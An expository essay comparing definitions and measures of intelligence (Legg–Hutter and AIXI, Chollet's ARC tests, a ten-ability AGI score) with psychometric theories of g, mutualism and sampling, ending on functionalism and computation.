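The researchers also tried a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the program could see only its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. So one general procedure can learn several games, but the researchers chose settings for each game, such as how far ahead the program looked, and the games were very simple compared with what people do.

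### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons. "Repeat" rewards the agent when it presses the same button as last time, and "Switch" rewards it when it presses the other one. The available reward is 1/2 for the second press, 1/4 for the third, and so on, so the total cannot exceed 1. Agent P always presses the same button, and agent Q always alternates. P therefore earns 1 in Repeat and 0 in Switch, and Q earns the reverse.

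On machine 1, the shortest program for Repeat is 3 bits long and the shortest program for Switch is 5 bits long. Repeat therefore has a weight of 2⁻³ = 0.125 and Switch has a weight of 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031, so agent P outscores agent Q by 0.125 to 0.031. Machine 2 has a built-in instruction for switching, so Switch takes 3 bits and Repeat takes 5. Q now outscores P by 0.125 to 0.031, although neither agent has changed.

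The table adds a third agent, R, which can learn. R first presses the same button twice. If that earns a reward, R keeps pressing that button, and if not, it alternates buttons from then on. R earns 1 in Repeat and 0.5 in Switch, where it misses the first reward.

| Agent | Reward in Repeat | Reward in Switch | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
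| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

R beats P on both machines, but it beats Q only on machine 1.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that any reference machine can run another machine's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K. But a 10-bit difference in K changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. They conceded that changing machines can alter the relative intelligence of agents, though they thought the effect would be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. R's lead over P is the kind of stability they expected.

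Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can have an arbitrarily large effect on an agent's score. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") or to 0 forever ("hell"). If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Anyone who knows AIXI's first action can therefore choose a reference machine on which AIXI scores almost zero. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

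AIXI can also behave badly if the machine that determines its weights is poorly chosen. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that ties AIXI to some habit. The prior gives most of the weight to a world that looks normal while the agent keeps the habit but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. Suppose AIXI gives this world a probability of 91% and ordinary worlds 9%, and measures future reward from 0 to 1. Breaking the habit is then worth at most 0.09, so AIXI keeps the habit if doing so is worth more than 0.1. Because the punishing world looks just like the ordinary ones until the habit is broken, AIXI never sees any evidence against it. An AIXI stuck with a habit of predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly would do worse than someone guessing by coin toss.

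This problem does not arise in sequence prediction. A bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, because the program receives the next item whatever it predicted, whereas AIXI observes the results of only the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. Their result is strong evidence against the claim in *Universal Intelligence* that the measure does not depend on subjective criteria. It is weaker evidence that rankings would change in practice, because Leike and Hutter deliberately built their machines to cause problems and regard them as unnatural.

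### Attempts at repair

The obvious fix is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a good way to define which ones are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

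*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one reference machine and use interpreters to write programs in their preferred languages. The proposal is about prediction, where the choice of machine matters less than it does for measuring intelligence. Agreeing on a machine for measuring intelligence would settle which ranking of agents to use, but would not make that ranking right. Switching reference machines can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, unlike switching from metres to feet, which never changes which of two people is taller.

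Researchers have had more success repairing the agent. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration reduces the harm from bad starting weights, and cite BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine it uses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior would then sometimes depart from its usual actions and discover that nothing terrible happened.

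But if the punishing world were real, the same experiment would ruin the agent. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions it already rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also does not fix the measure, because any agent's score still depends on the reference machine.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that the problem is general. What software does depends on the machine that interprets it, so any claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective. An engineer can accept this because she knows which machine her program will run on. But she still has to choose which environments matter, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

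### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. Roughly, a system's intelligence is the average, over a set of tasks, of

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

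Chollet divides the skill a system gains by its prior knowledge and experience, because a developer can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. By this measure, if two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has shown more intelligence.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about what should count toward intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that answers every question from a gigantic table of prepared answers, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care how such a machine works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Chollet's definition treats the table as prior knowledge, so the machine is very unintelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue against including efficiency, because a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just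 because its brain is smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain size or electricity, but it doesn't apply to Chollet's definition, which counts knowledge and experience. The two definitions partly agree about experience, because an agent that learns quickly misses less reward and so gets a higher Legg–Hutter score.

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles called ARC. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs a series of such tests, and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the games. The designers try to limit the value of prior knowledge by making the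 games new and relying only on basic concepts that everyone has. They measure experience by counting the player's actions. To set a human baseline, they tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the OpenAI model's best score was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

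| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness raised the same model's score by 36 percentage points at the same "max" setting. Within the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning setting made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

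The Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter harness at "max", Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient. In a comment that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result effectively human parity on the benchmark.

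This does not settle how intelligent Astra is on Chollet's definition, because the action count covers only experience within a game and leaves out the enormous amount of text and other material that developers train a model on. The designers hope that new games make this prior knowledge less useful, but they don't measure it and divide by it as Chollet's formula requires. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games are far simpler and less open-ended than the real world.

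### Scoring ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, requires AGI to at least match a well-educated adult, a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues rejected as inconsistent. Hendrycks and his co-authors turn this standard into a score based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results and which sorts mental abilities into broad groups such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. They test ten abilities, each weighted 10%, and add the results into an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5.

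The ten abilities are weighted equally to reward breadth, so a system cannot score well on the strength of one or two alone. But the total can hide a large gap. A system with no memory could still score 90%, although it might be unable to do most jobs. The ten separate scores therefore show what a system can do better than the total does.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can pick the tests a system happens to do well on. It also criticizes the definition for not stating whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies, and for using "breadth" to mean covering ten areas rather than coping with unfamiliar conditions.

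Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection to this kind of test in 2007. When a person takes an IQ test, the examiner can assume that the person has abilities beyond special methods for answering IQ questions. A computer program could have only those methods and be nearly useless at anything else. Adding more tests makes this less likely, but someone has to decide which ones to add.

### Ranking systems and building them

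These definitions measure intelligence but don't show engineers how to build or increase it. The Legg–Hutter formula is designed to apply regardless of how an agent works. Chollet's formula gives a higher score to a system that learns from fewer examples, but doesn't specify how to build one. Hendrycks's ten scores are more useful because developers can use them to find where a system is weak, such as in memory. However, they don't show what causes a weakness or whether fixing it would improve the other nine scores.

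In Astra's results, for example, keeping the model's reasoning between requests raised its performance across many different games, which is some of what a hook should do. But the evidence comes from one family of games, and nobody could have derived the change from Chollet's definition, which only helped people notice that the change had worked.

AIXI goes further, because it is a procedure as well as a standard. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". AIXI therefore answers much of the charge that "intelligence" is an empty word. XiXiDu complained that a prediction stays the same if "magic" replaces "intelligence". But AIXI, unlike magic, has a definition whose consequences mathematicians can work out, including the unfavorable ones that Leike and Hutter found.

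The answer is incomplete, however. Leike and Hutter showed that almost any computable agent comes close to the top score on some reference machine, so "maximally intelligent" excludes very little until someone chooses the machine. AIXI also doesn't explain how people or existing AI systems manage to be intelligent with limited time and memory. Like a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game, it can be described briefly but is useless as it stands.

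AIXI cannot be run, but it may still suggest practical methods. Chess programs look a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the game, and the program that learned Pacman simplified AIXI in much the same way. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text can count as approximating AIXI's method of prediction, and that AIXI suggests adding explicit planning. But they admit that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that practical methods that scale up remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for building an engine.

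More computation can improve approximations of AIXI, within limits. In the 2009 experiments, sampling more possible futures improved play in several of the games without any game-specific work. The gains stopped once play was nearly optimal, and the program could not learn a pattern missing from its restricted set of environments, however much it sampled. Less restricted versions would keep improving for longer, but Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in intelligence.

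## What correlated test scores show about a common cause

None of these definitions shows whether success at different tasks has a common cause, which an engineer would want to know before looking for a single thing to improve. The main evidence is the positive manifold, the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) call it one of the most robust findings in psychology in *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process*.

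In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that marks in different subjects were correlated among the schoolchildren he studied. Their marks in French and English, for example, had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. He proposed that one underlying factor, g, contributes to every score.

### Spearman's model

In Spearman's model, a person's score on test i is

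xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ.

Here g is the person's level of the general factor, and λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on g. The last term, sᵢ, is everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, so two tests can correlate only through g. If all the scores are on the same scale, the correlation between tests i and k is λᵢ × λₖ.

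Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.9 on a single factor, arithmetic 0.8, puzzles 0.7 and memory 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.72 and puzzles and memory at 0.42, and the product of those two correlations is 0.30. The product is also 0.30 if vocabulary is paired with puzzles (0.63) and arithmetic with memory (0.48), or vocabulary with memory (0.54) and arithmetic with puzzles (0.56). If puzzles and memory instead correlated at 0.6 in real scores and nothing else changed, the first product would be 0.43, and no single factor could produce all six correlations.

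Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of 58%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the average is usually 40–60% for real test batteries, although it depends on the tests and on who takes them. These percentages describe differences between people's scores, so they don't show how much g contributes when one person solves a problem.

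Real scores usually break Spearman's rule, because similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more than their loadings on g imply. Psychologists therefore added broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, to their models. In a higher-order model, g affects the broad abilities, which in turn affect the scores. In a bi-factor model, each score depends directly on both g and a narrower factor independent of g.

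### What a good fit shows

*Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes a warning from the psychologist Riet van Bork and colleagues that any data with a positive manifold, meaning that all the tests correlate positively with each other, will support a general factor model, whether or not a general factor produced them. This is true in the sense that a statistician can always compute a factor from such data that correlates positively with every test. Spearman's rule is stricter because it requires a single factor to reproduce all the correlations exactly, but data from quite different mechanisms can meet that standard too.

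The economist Noah Smith gives a simple example of a general factor without a general ability in his blog post *Nuthin' but a 'g' thang* (2013). He supposes that people can do most simple mental tasks by picturing things, by manipulating symbols, or by some of both, and that skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. If X and Y are the two skills, and test m gives them weights bₘ and cₘ, the covariance of tests m and n is

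bₘbₙVar(X) + cₘcₙVar(Y).

The correlation between two tests is positive whenever their weights on the skills are positive. Suppose one test counts skill at picturing things three times as much as skill with symbols, another does the opposite, and the two skills are unrelated and vary equally. Ignoring measurement error, the tests correlate at 0.6, even though each relies mainly on a different skill. Smith notes that researchers could separate the skills only if they had several tests that each used just one, and such tests are hard to design.

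One of Smith's readers replied that until somebody finds tests that don't correlate, the simplest theory is a single g. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict who will do well. A g score predicts school results, job performance and income whether g is one thing or two, and Smith agrees that a school sorting pupils into classes doesn't need to know which. But the difference matters for what he calls "smart-ification technology", which he wants, because improving a person's ability to picture things would do little for their score on a test that relies on symbols.

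### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on mental tests could all correlate positively without a common cause. He supposed that the mind has a large number of small elements and that each test uses a sample of them. In his model, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a person's strength in one doesn't help predict their strength in the others. Each test uses 500 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements.

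1. If each element's strength has a variance of 1 across people, the sum of 500 independent elements has a variance of 500.
2. Any given element has a one in two chance of being in the first test and a one in two chance of being in the second. The expected number in both is 1,000 × ½ × ½ = 250.
3. Only the shared elements make the two scores vary together, so the expected covariance is 250.
4. The expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5.

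Chance rarely changes the overlap by more than 16 elements, so nearly all pairs of tests correlate at between 0.47 and 0.53. A psychologist analysing the scores would find a general factor that accounted for about half of the variance, as in real data. More generally, if one test uses a proportion p of the elements and another uses q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. This has the same form as Spearman's λᵢ × λₖ, so the scores would fit his rule almost exactly, and a test's loading on g would reflect how many elements it used.

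Van der Maas and colleagues review three objections to Thomson's model. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few elements. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while tests as similar as repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can leave a person with one very specific impairment, whereas Thomson's model seems to predict general ones. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid the evidence for these objections is. They think some overlap between tests is inevitable because it seems impossible to design a test that uses only one ability.

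### The mutualism model

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. For example, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what more words mean. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit from each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

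The sum runs over all the other abilities j. The terms are as follows.

- xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the pace of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level at which the ability would stop growing without help from the others. It depends on both genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first part of the equation describes an ability that grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at Kᵢ. The second part adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

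xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

In van der Maas's simulations, a person's limits for different abilities are unrelated, so there is no single source of differences between people. But the abilities still end up correlated. With ten abilities whose limits vary equally, and with every M equal to just 0.075, any two abilities have a correlation of about 0.5 once they stop growing. Abilities can still end up correlated when they help each other unequally, and even when a few hold others back.

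Van der Maas and colleagues report that a model in which every ability helps every other equally implies exactly the same covariances as a model with a single factor on which all tests load equally. Nobody could use the correlations from one round of testing to tell the two models apart, however many people took the tests.

Testing people twice can show whether ability in one area predicts improvement in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than either g theory or investment theory, which holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. This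 is good evidence for mutualism, but nobody intervened to change anyone's vocabulary, so something unmeasured, such as a demanding school, could have produced the same pattern.

Gilles Gignac, a critic of the model, objects that g is stable from the age of three. If the correlations arose because abilities improve one another, they should be weak in young children and strengthen later. Van der Maas and a colleague have replied that the premise is wrong.

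### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a newer version of the sampling model. It proposes that tests in different domains correlate because most of them require the same executive processes, which direct attention and keep information in mind. Other processes serve a single domain, such as language or spatial thinking.

Kovacs and Conway also disagree with Thomson about how the parts combine. In Thomson's model, the score is a sum, so a strong element can make up for a weak one. In their process overlap theory, a weak executive process such as attention acts as a bottleneck, even for someone with strong language skills.

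In a simplified version, a person solves a verbal problem only if attention and language both succeed. If attention succeeds 50% of the time and language 90% of the time, the person solves 45% of the problems. Perfecting the person's language would raise this only to 50%, but improving attention to 90% would raise it to 81%. For someone whose attention already succeeds 98% of the time, perfecting it would add less than two percentage points.

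### What each model predicts about improving one part

The models can produce similar correlations, but they make different predictions about what would happen if somebody improved one part of the mind.

| Model | What somebody improves | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's model | g | Every score rises in proportion to its loading |
| Spearman's model | The part specific to one test | Only that test's score rises |
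| Sampling | One element out of 1,000 | About half of the scores rise, each by very little |
| Mutualism | The limit on one ability | That ability rises, and the others follow over time by smaller amounts |
| Process overlap | One executive process | Scores rise on the tasks, and for the people, that this process was holding back |

In the sampling example, improving one element by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) would raise the score on each test that uses it by 0.045 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of a point on a test scored like an IQ test. But improving all 1,000 elements by 0.045 standard deviations each would raise every test score by a full standard deviation. A nutrient that every brain cell needs might do this. So Thomson's model rules out a common cause of the differences between people, but it still allows a single intervention to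 raise every score.

In the mutualism example, suppose all ten abilities have a limit of 10. With the others' help, each grows to 30.8. Raising one limit to 11 raises that ability to 31.9 and each of the others to 31.0, so the other nine together gain more than the one whose limit changed. But the final levels depend only on the limits and on how much the abilities help each other. If a course raised one ability without changing either of these, the ability would drift back to its old level.

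Van der Maas and colleagues think g theory, sampling and mutualism may each be partly right, and have combined them in one network model. Some abilities in this network are more strongly connected than others, and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, may be one of these. A measure of working memory could then correlate almost perfectly with g, even if g were only a summary of the network. Anyone looking for something to engineer or enhance might start with such a well-connected ability.

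*Toward a theory of intelligence* argues that the correlations between abilities are not fixed. Society could weaken them by choosing to improve some abilities and not others, unless the brain were built so that improving one ability always improved them all. The commentary cites people affected by injury, unusual stress, or phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, as evidence that the brain is not built that way. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity that always rises and falls as a whole. But it does not count against Spearman's model, which allows the part specific to each ability to change separately, and it does not rule out improving every ability at once.

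### Looking for g in the brain

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Adam Hampshire, Roger Highfield, Beth Parkin and Adrian Owen investigated where the correlations come from. They collected the scores of more than 44,000 people who took 12 online tests, including tests of memory for digits, mental rotation and deductive reasoning. They also used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan 16 people who did the same tests.

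Hampshire and his co-authors found three factors in the online scores, for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. In the scans they identified two separate brain networks, one more active in memory tasks and the other in reasoning tasks. Tests that depended more on the memory factor also tended to use the memory network more, and the same was true of reasoning. They concluded that g arises because most tests use more than one network, and the university said in its press release that the research "debunks the IQ myth". Their explanation resembles Thomson's, but with a few large parts in place of many small ones.

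Haier and colleagues objected that the separate factors came from a choice the researchers made. Factor analysis does not give a unique answer, because a statistician can describe the same correlations with different axes, which is called "rotating" the factors. Suppose two memory tests and two reasoning tests have the loadings below.

| | First factor | Second factor | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
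|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The first two columns describe a strong general factor and a weaker one that separates memory from reasoning. The last two describe independent factors for memory and reasoning. Both descriptions imply that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65 and tests of different kinds at 0.33, so the scores fit both equally well. Haier and colleagues point out that Hampshire's own brain data had a strong general factor before rotation, which could be a "neuro-g". They compare the choice between descriptions to looking at a building from the front or from the roof.

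They also criticised the sample. Hampshire and his co-authors did not give the ages, sexes or range of ability of the 16 people in the scanner, and three of them did not fit the two-network pattern. If most of the 16 were university students, their narrow range of ability could have affected the correlations.

Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about ‘Fractionating Human Intelligence’*, replied that brain scans can help settle which rotation is right, because researchers can measure how active each region is during a task compared with rest without using factor analysis. Across the 12 tasks, regions in the same network were active together, with correlations of around 0.9 in several cases, and there were no significant correlations between the two networks. The general factor in the brain data was also almost unrelated to the general factor in the online scores (a correlation of 0.17,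 not statistically significant). Hampshire and Owen attributed the three exceptions to noise, such as head movements.

Hampshire and Owen make the stronger argument about rotation. A general factor in brain activity that does not match the general factor in test scores is a poor candidate for neuro-g. But their evidence concerns which networks a task uses, whereas g describes differences between people. Two networks could do different jobs and still both work well in the same people, just as people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. For instance, those people could have healthier blood vessels or faster nerve fibres.

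Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014) raised this problem in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*. *Brief response to Ashton and colleagues regarding Fractionating Human Intelligence*, by Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues, describes their objection as the claim that the analysis wrongly assumes the networks' capacities are uncorrelated. Hampshire and Owen accept that the capacities could in principle be highly correlated. They argue that if differences between people came entirely from something spread across the whole brain, the memory and reasoning factors in the online scores would not have matched the brain networks. That rules out a g that explains everything, which nobody in this debate was defending, since Haier and colleagues put the share that g explains at about half. In a further reply, *Yes, but flaws remain*, Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) repeated their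 doubts about the factor analysis and the sample.

The study is therefore good evidence that performance on mental tests depends on more than one module. But 16 people are too few to show whether those with a better memory network also have a better reasoning network, so the study is only weak evidence about whether differences between people in these modules have a common cause.

### Recent comparisons of the models

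Researchers have also compared how well the models fit real test scores. Bi-factor models fit better than higher-order models in more than 90% of comparisons, according to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*. This poses a difficulty for g theory, which the higher-order model represents. Some psychologists suspected the fit statistics were biased towards the bi-factor model because it is more flexible.

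Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* They used simulated data, so they knew which model had produced each set of scores. They generated 1,000 sets from a higher-order model, 1,000 from a bi-factor model, and 1,000 from a network model in which the tests are linked directly and there is no g. Each set contained scores for 1,425 simulated people on the 15 parts of a widely used adult IQ test. They then fitted all three models to every set.

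When the higher-order model was the true one, the bi-factor model scored better in only 5.9%, 3.3% or none of the cases, depending on which of three criteria was used. So bias toward the bi-factor model does not explain why the higher-order model loses so often with real data. When the network was the true model, the bi-factor model beat the higher-order model every time, although both were wrong. A network could therefore have produced the results in the literature.

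A true bi-factor model could also have produced them, but it should then fit real data almost perfectly, and its published fit is only adequate to good. Kan and colleagues therefore consider the network explanation more plausible. They also cite earlier studies of the same IQ test in which network models fitted better than bi-factor models.

These results count against the standard higher-order version of g theory, but they don't establish that abilities help one another. Kan and colleagues chose the network's links by searching real scores for the connections that fitted best, and they have not tested whether networks also tend to fit best when every model under comparison is wrong. A link in their network shows that two scores are still related after allowing for all the others, but not which ability, if either, helps the other. They acknowledge that statistical analysis alone can never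 reveal the true mechanism, because somebody can always find another model that fits equally well. For instance, a defender of g could add a few extra connections to the higher-order model.

Two other recent studies also leave the choice open. *Validation of an Adaptive Assessment of Executive Functions (Adaptive Cognitive Evaluation-Explorer)*, published in 2025, examined scores on tests of executive processes and found support for "a hierarchical or mutualistic structure". So it is also unclear whether the processes that Kovacs and Conway use to explain g share a common cause. *Choosing explanation over performance*, from December 2024, used machine learning to predict the intelligence scores of 610 people from the connections in their brains. The 1,000 most useful connections predicted general intelligence as well as all the connections did, and they were spread widely across the brain.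 This makes it unlikely that g comes from one small region, but either Thomson's elements or a common cause such as the quality of nerve fibres could produce this pattern.

Better evidence would come from changing one ability and seeing what happens to the others, as training and education studies try to do.

### Differences between people and the mechanism in each person

Even proof that g was a single cause of differences between people would not explain how anybody thinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes an analogy to flight. Someone who wants to build the first heavier-than-air flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air, rather than measure how well individual pigeons fly and look for a "Fly-Q" factor that predicts both their speed and how tightly they turn.

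There might well be such a factor, because healthy young pigeons probably fly faster and turn better than old or sick ones. Health could then be a real common cause of the differences, and a vet could improve a pigeon's flying in every respect by improving its health. But health would not explain how wings produce lift, and we could not learn from the factor that wings matter, because every pigeon has them.

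A pattern across people can even be the reverse of what happens in each person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any typist who tries to type faster will probably make more mistakes. An engineer who relied on the correlation across typists would wrongly advise them to type faster to make fewer mistakes.

The pigeon analogy is a stronger objection to using g to build intelligence than to using it to enhance intelligence. To raise a person's ability, someone could start from whatever makes other people more able, just as the vet could start from what makes some pigeons healthier. Building a mind also requires the parts that all people share, which cannot be identified from g. The same caution applies to looking for a general factor in the scores of AI models.

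Yudkowsky thinks comparing humans with chimpanzees gives much better evidence of general intelligence than g does. People can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and chimpanzees can do neither. Evolution had no chance to prepare humans for either task, so he infers that both tasks must involve some of the same mental work, which humans do better than chimpanzees do. On this view, people underestimate how much different tasks have in common because they notice the surface differences. An ancient Greek might have thought fighting with a spear had nothing in common with steering a ship, because he did not know that the same parts of the brain control movement in both.

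This is a good reason to think that humans have abilities that are useful for many kinds of task, including new ones, but it doesn't show that there is only one such ability. Humans and chimpanzees differ in many ways, including language and how much they learn from earlier generations, and no human could have reached Mars alone. Yudkowsky himself expects the difference to be a set of things, such as new mental procedures, improvements to old ones and a larger brain, and he says nobody knows how many there are.

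## Functionalism and the case that a mind is a computation

However many changes made humans more able than chimpanzees, an engineer could build them into a machine only if intelligence depends on how a brain works, not what it is made of. Functionalists think it does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave their best-known argument in 1967. The brains of an octopus and a dog are built very differently, yet both animals can be hungry, so hunger cannot be one physical state of a dog's brain. Putnam proposed that hunger is whatever state plays a certain role, such as making an animal that lacks food look for some. On this view, different materials can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

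Putnam took his model from computers. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest version of the theory, in which mental states are states of a Turing machine. A table defines each state by what the machine does in that state when it receives a given input. The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the idea to whole sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about payments, although no shared physical property makes a coin, a cheque and a string of shells money. Psychologists might likewise find laws of thought that hold for creatures with very different brains. Fodor also argued that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the head, though he doubted that this could explain general reasoning.

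Something can be multiply realisable without being realisable in every material or being a computation. A corkscrew is anything that pulls corks in a certain way. It can be made of steel or brass but not butter, and it doesn't compute. Similarly, the octopus shows that more than one material can support hunger, but not that silicon can, or that hunger's role is a computation. Block accordingly separates the claim that mental states are functional states from the claim that explaining a mind is like providing a computer program.

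Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, went further in 1976 with their physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine, such as a digital computer, that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and copies and changes those expressions. They claimed that a large enough symbol system could have general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence must be a symbol system. Their evidence included the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the 1950s, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic.

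The second half of the hypothesis now looks doubtful. A neural network represents a word or an object by a pattern across many units, so a single unit may stand for nothing in particular. But the network still computes, so people who think minds are computations can give up the symbols. The philosopher David Chalmers does so in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which defends a "minimal computationalism" that leaves open which kind of computation a mind is.

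### When a physical system implements a computation

A computation is abstract and a brain is physical, so anyone who says a brain carries out a computation has to explain how the two are related. According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation when the causes and effects inside the system mirror the computation's rules.

Suppose two children, Ann and Bob, count the people who come through a gate. Each has a flag, which is either up (1) or down (0), and both flags start down. Ann changes the position of her flag whenever somebody comes through. Bob changes his whenever Ann lowers hers.

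| Ann's and Bob's flags now | If nobody comes through | If somebody comes through |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann's flag counts for one and Bob's for two, the flags show 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again.

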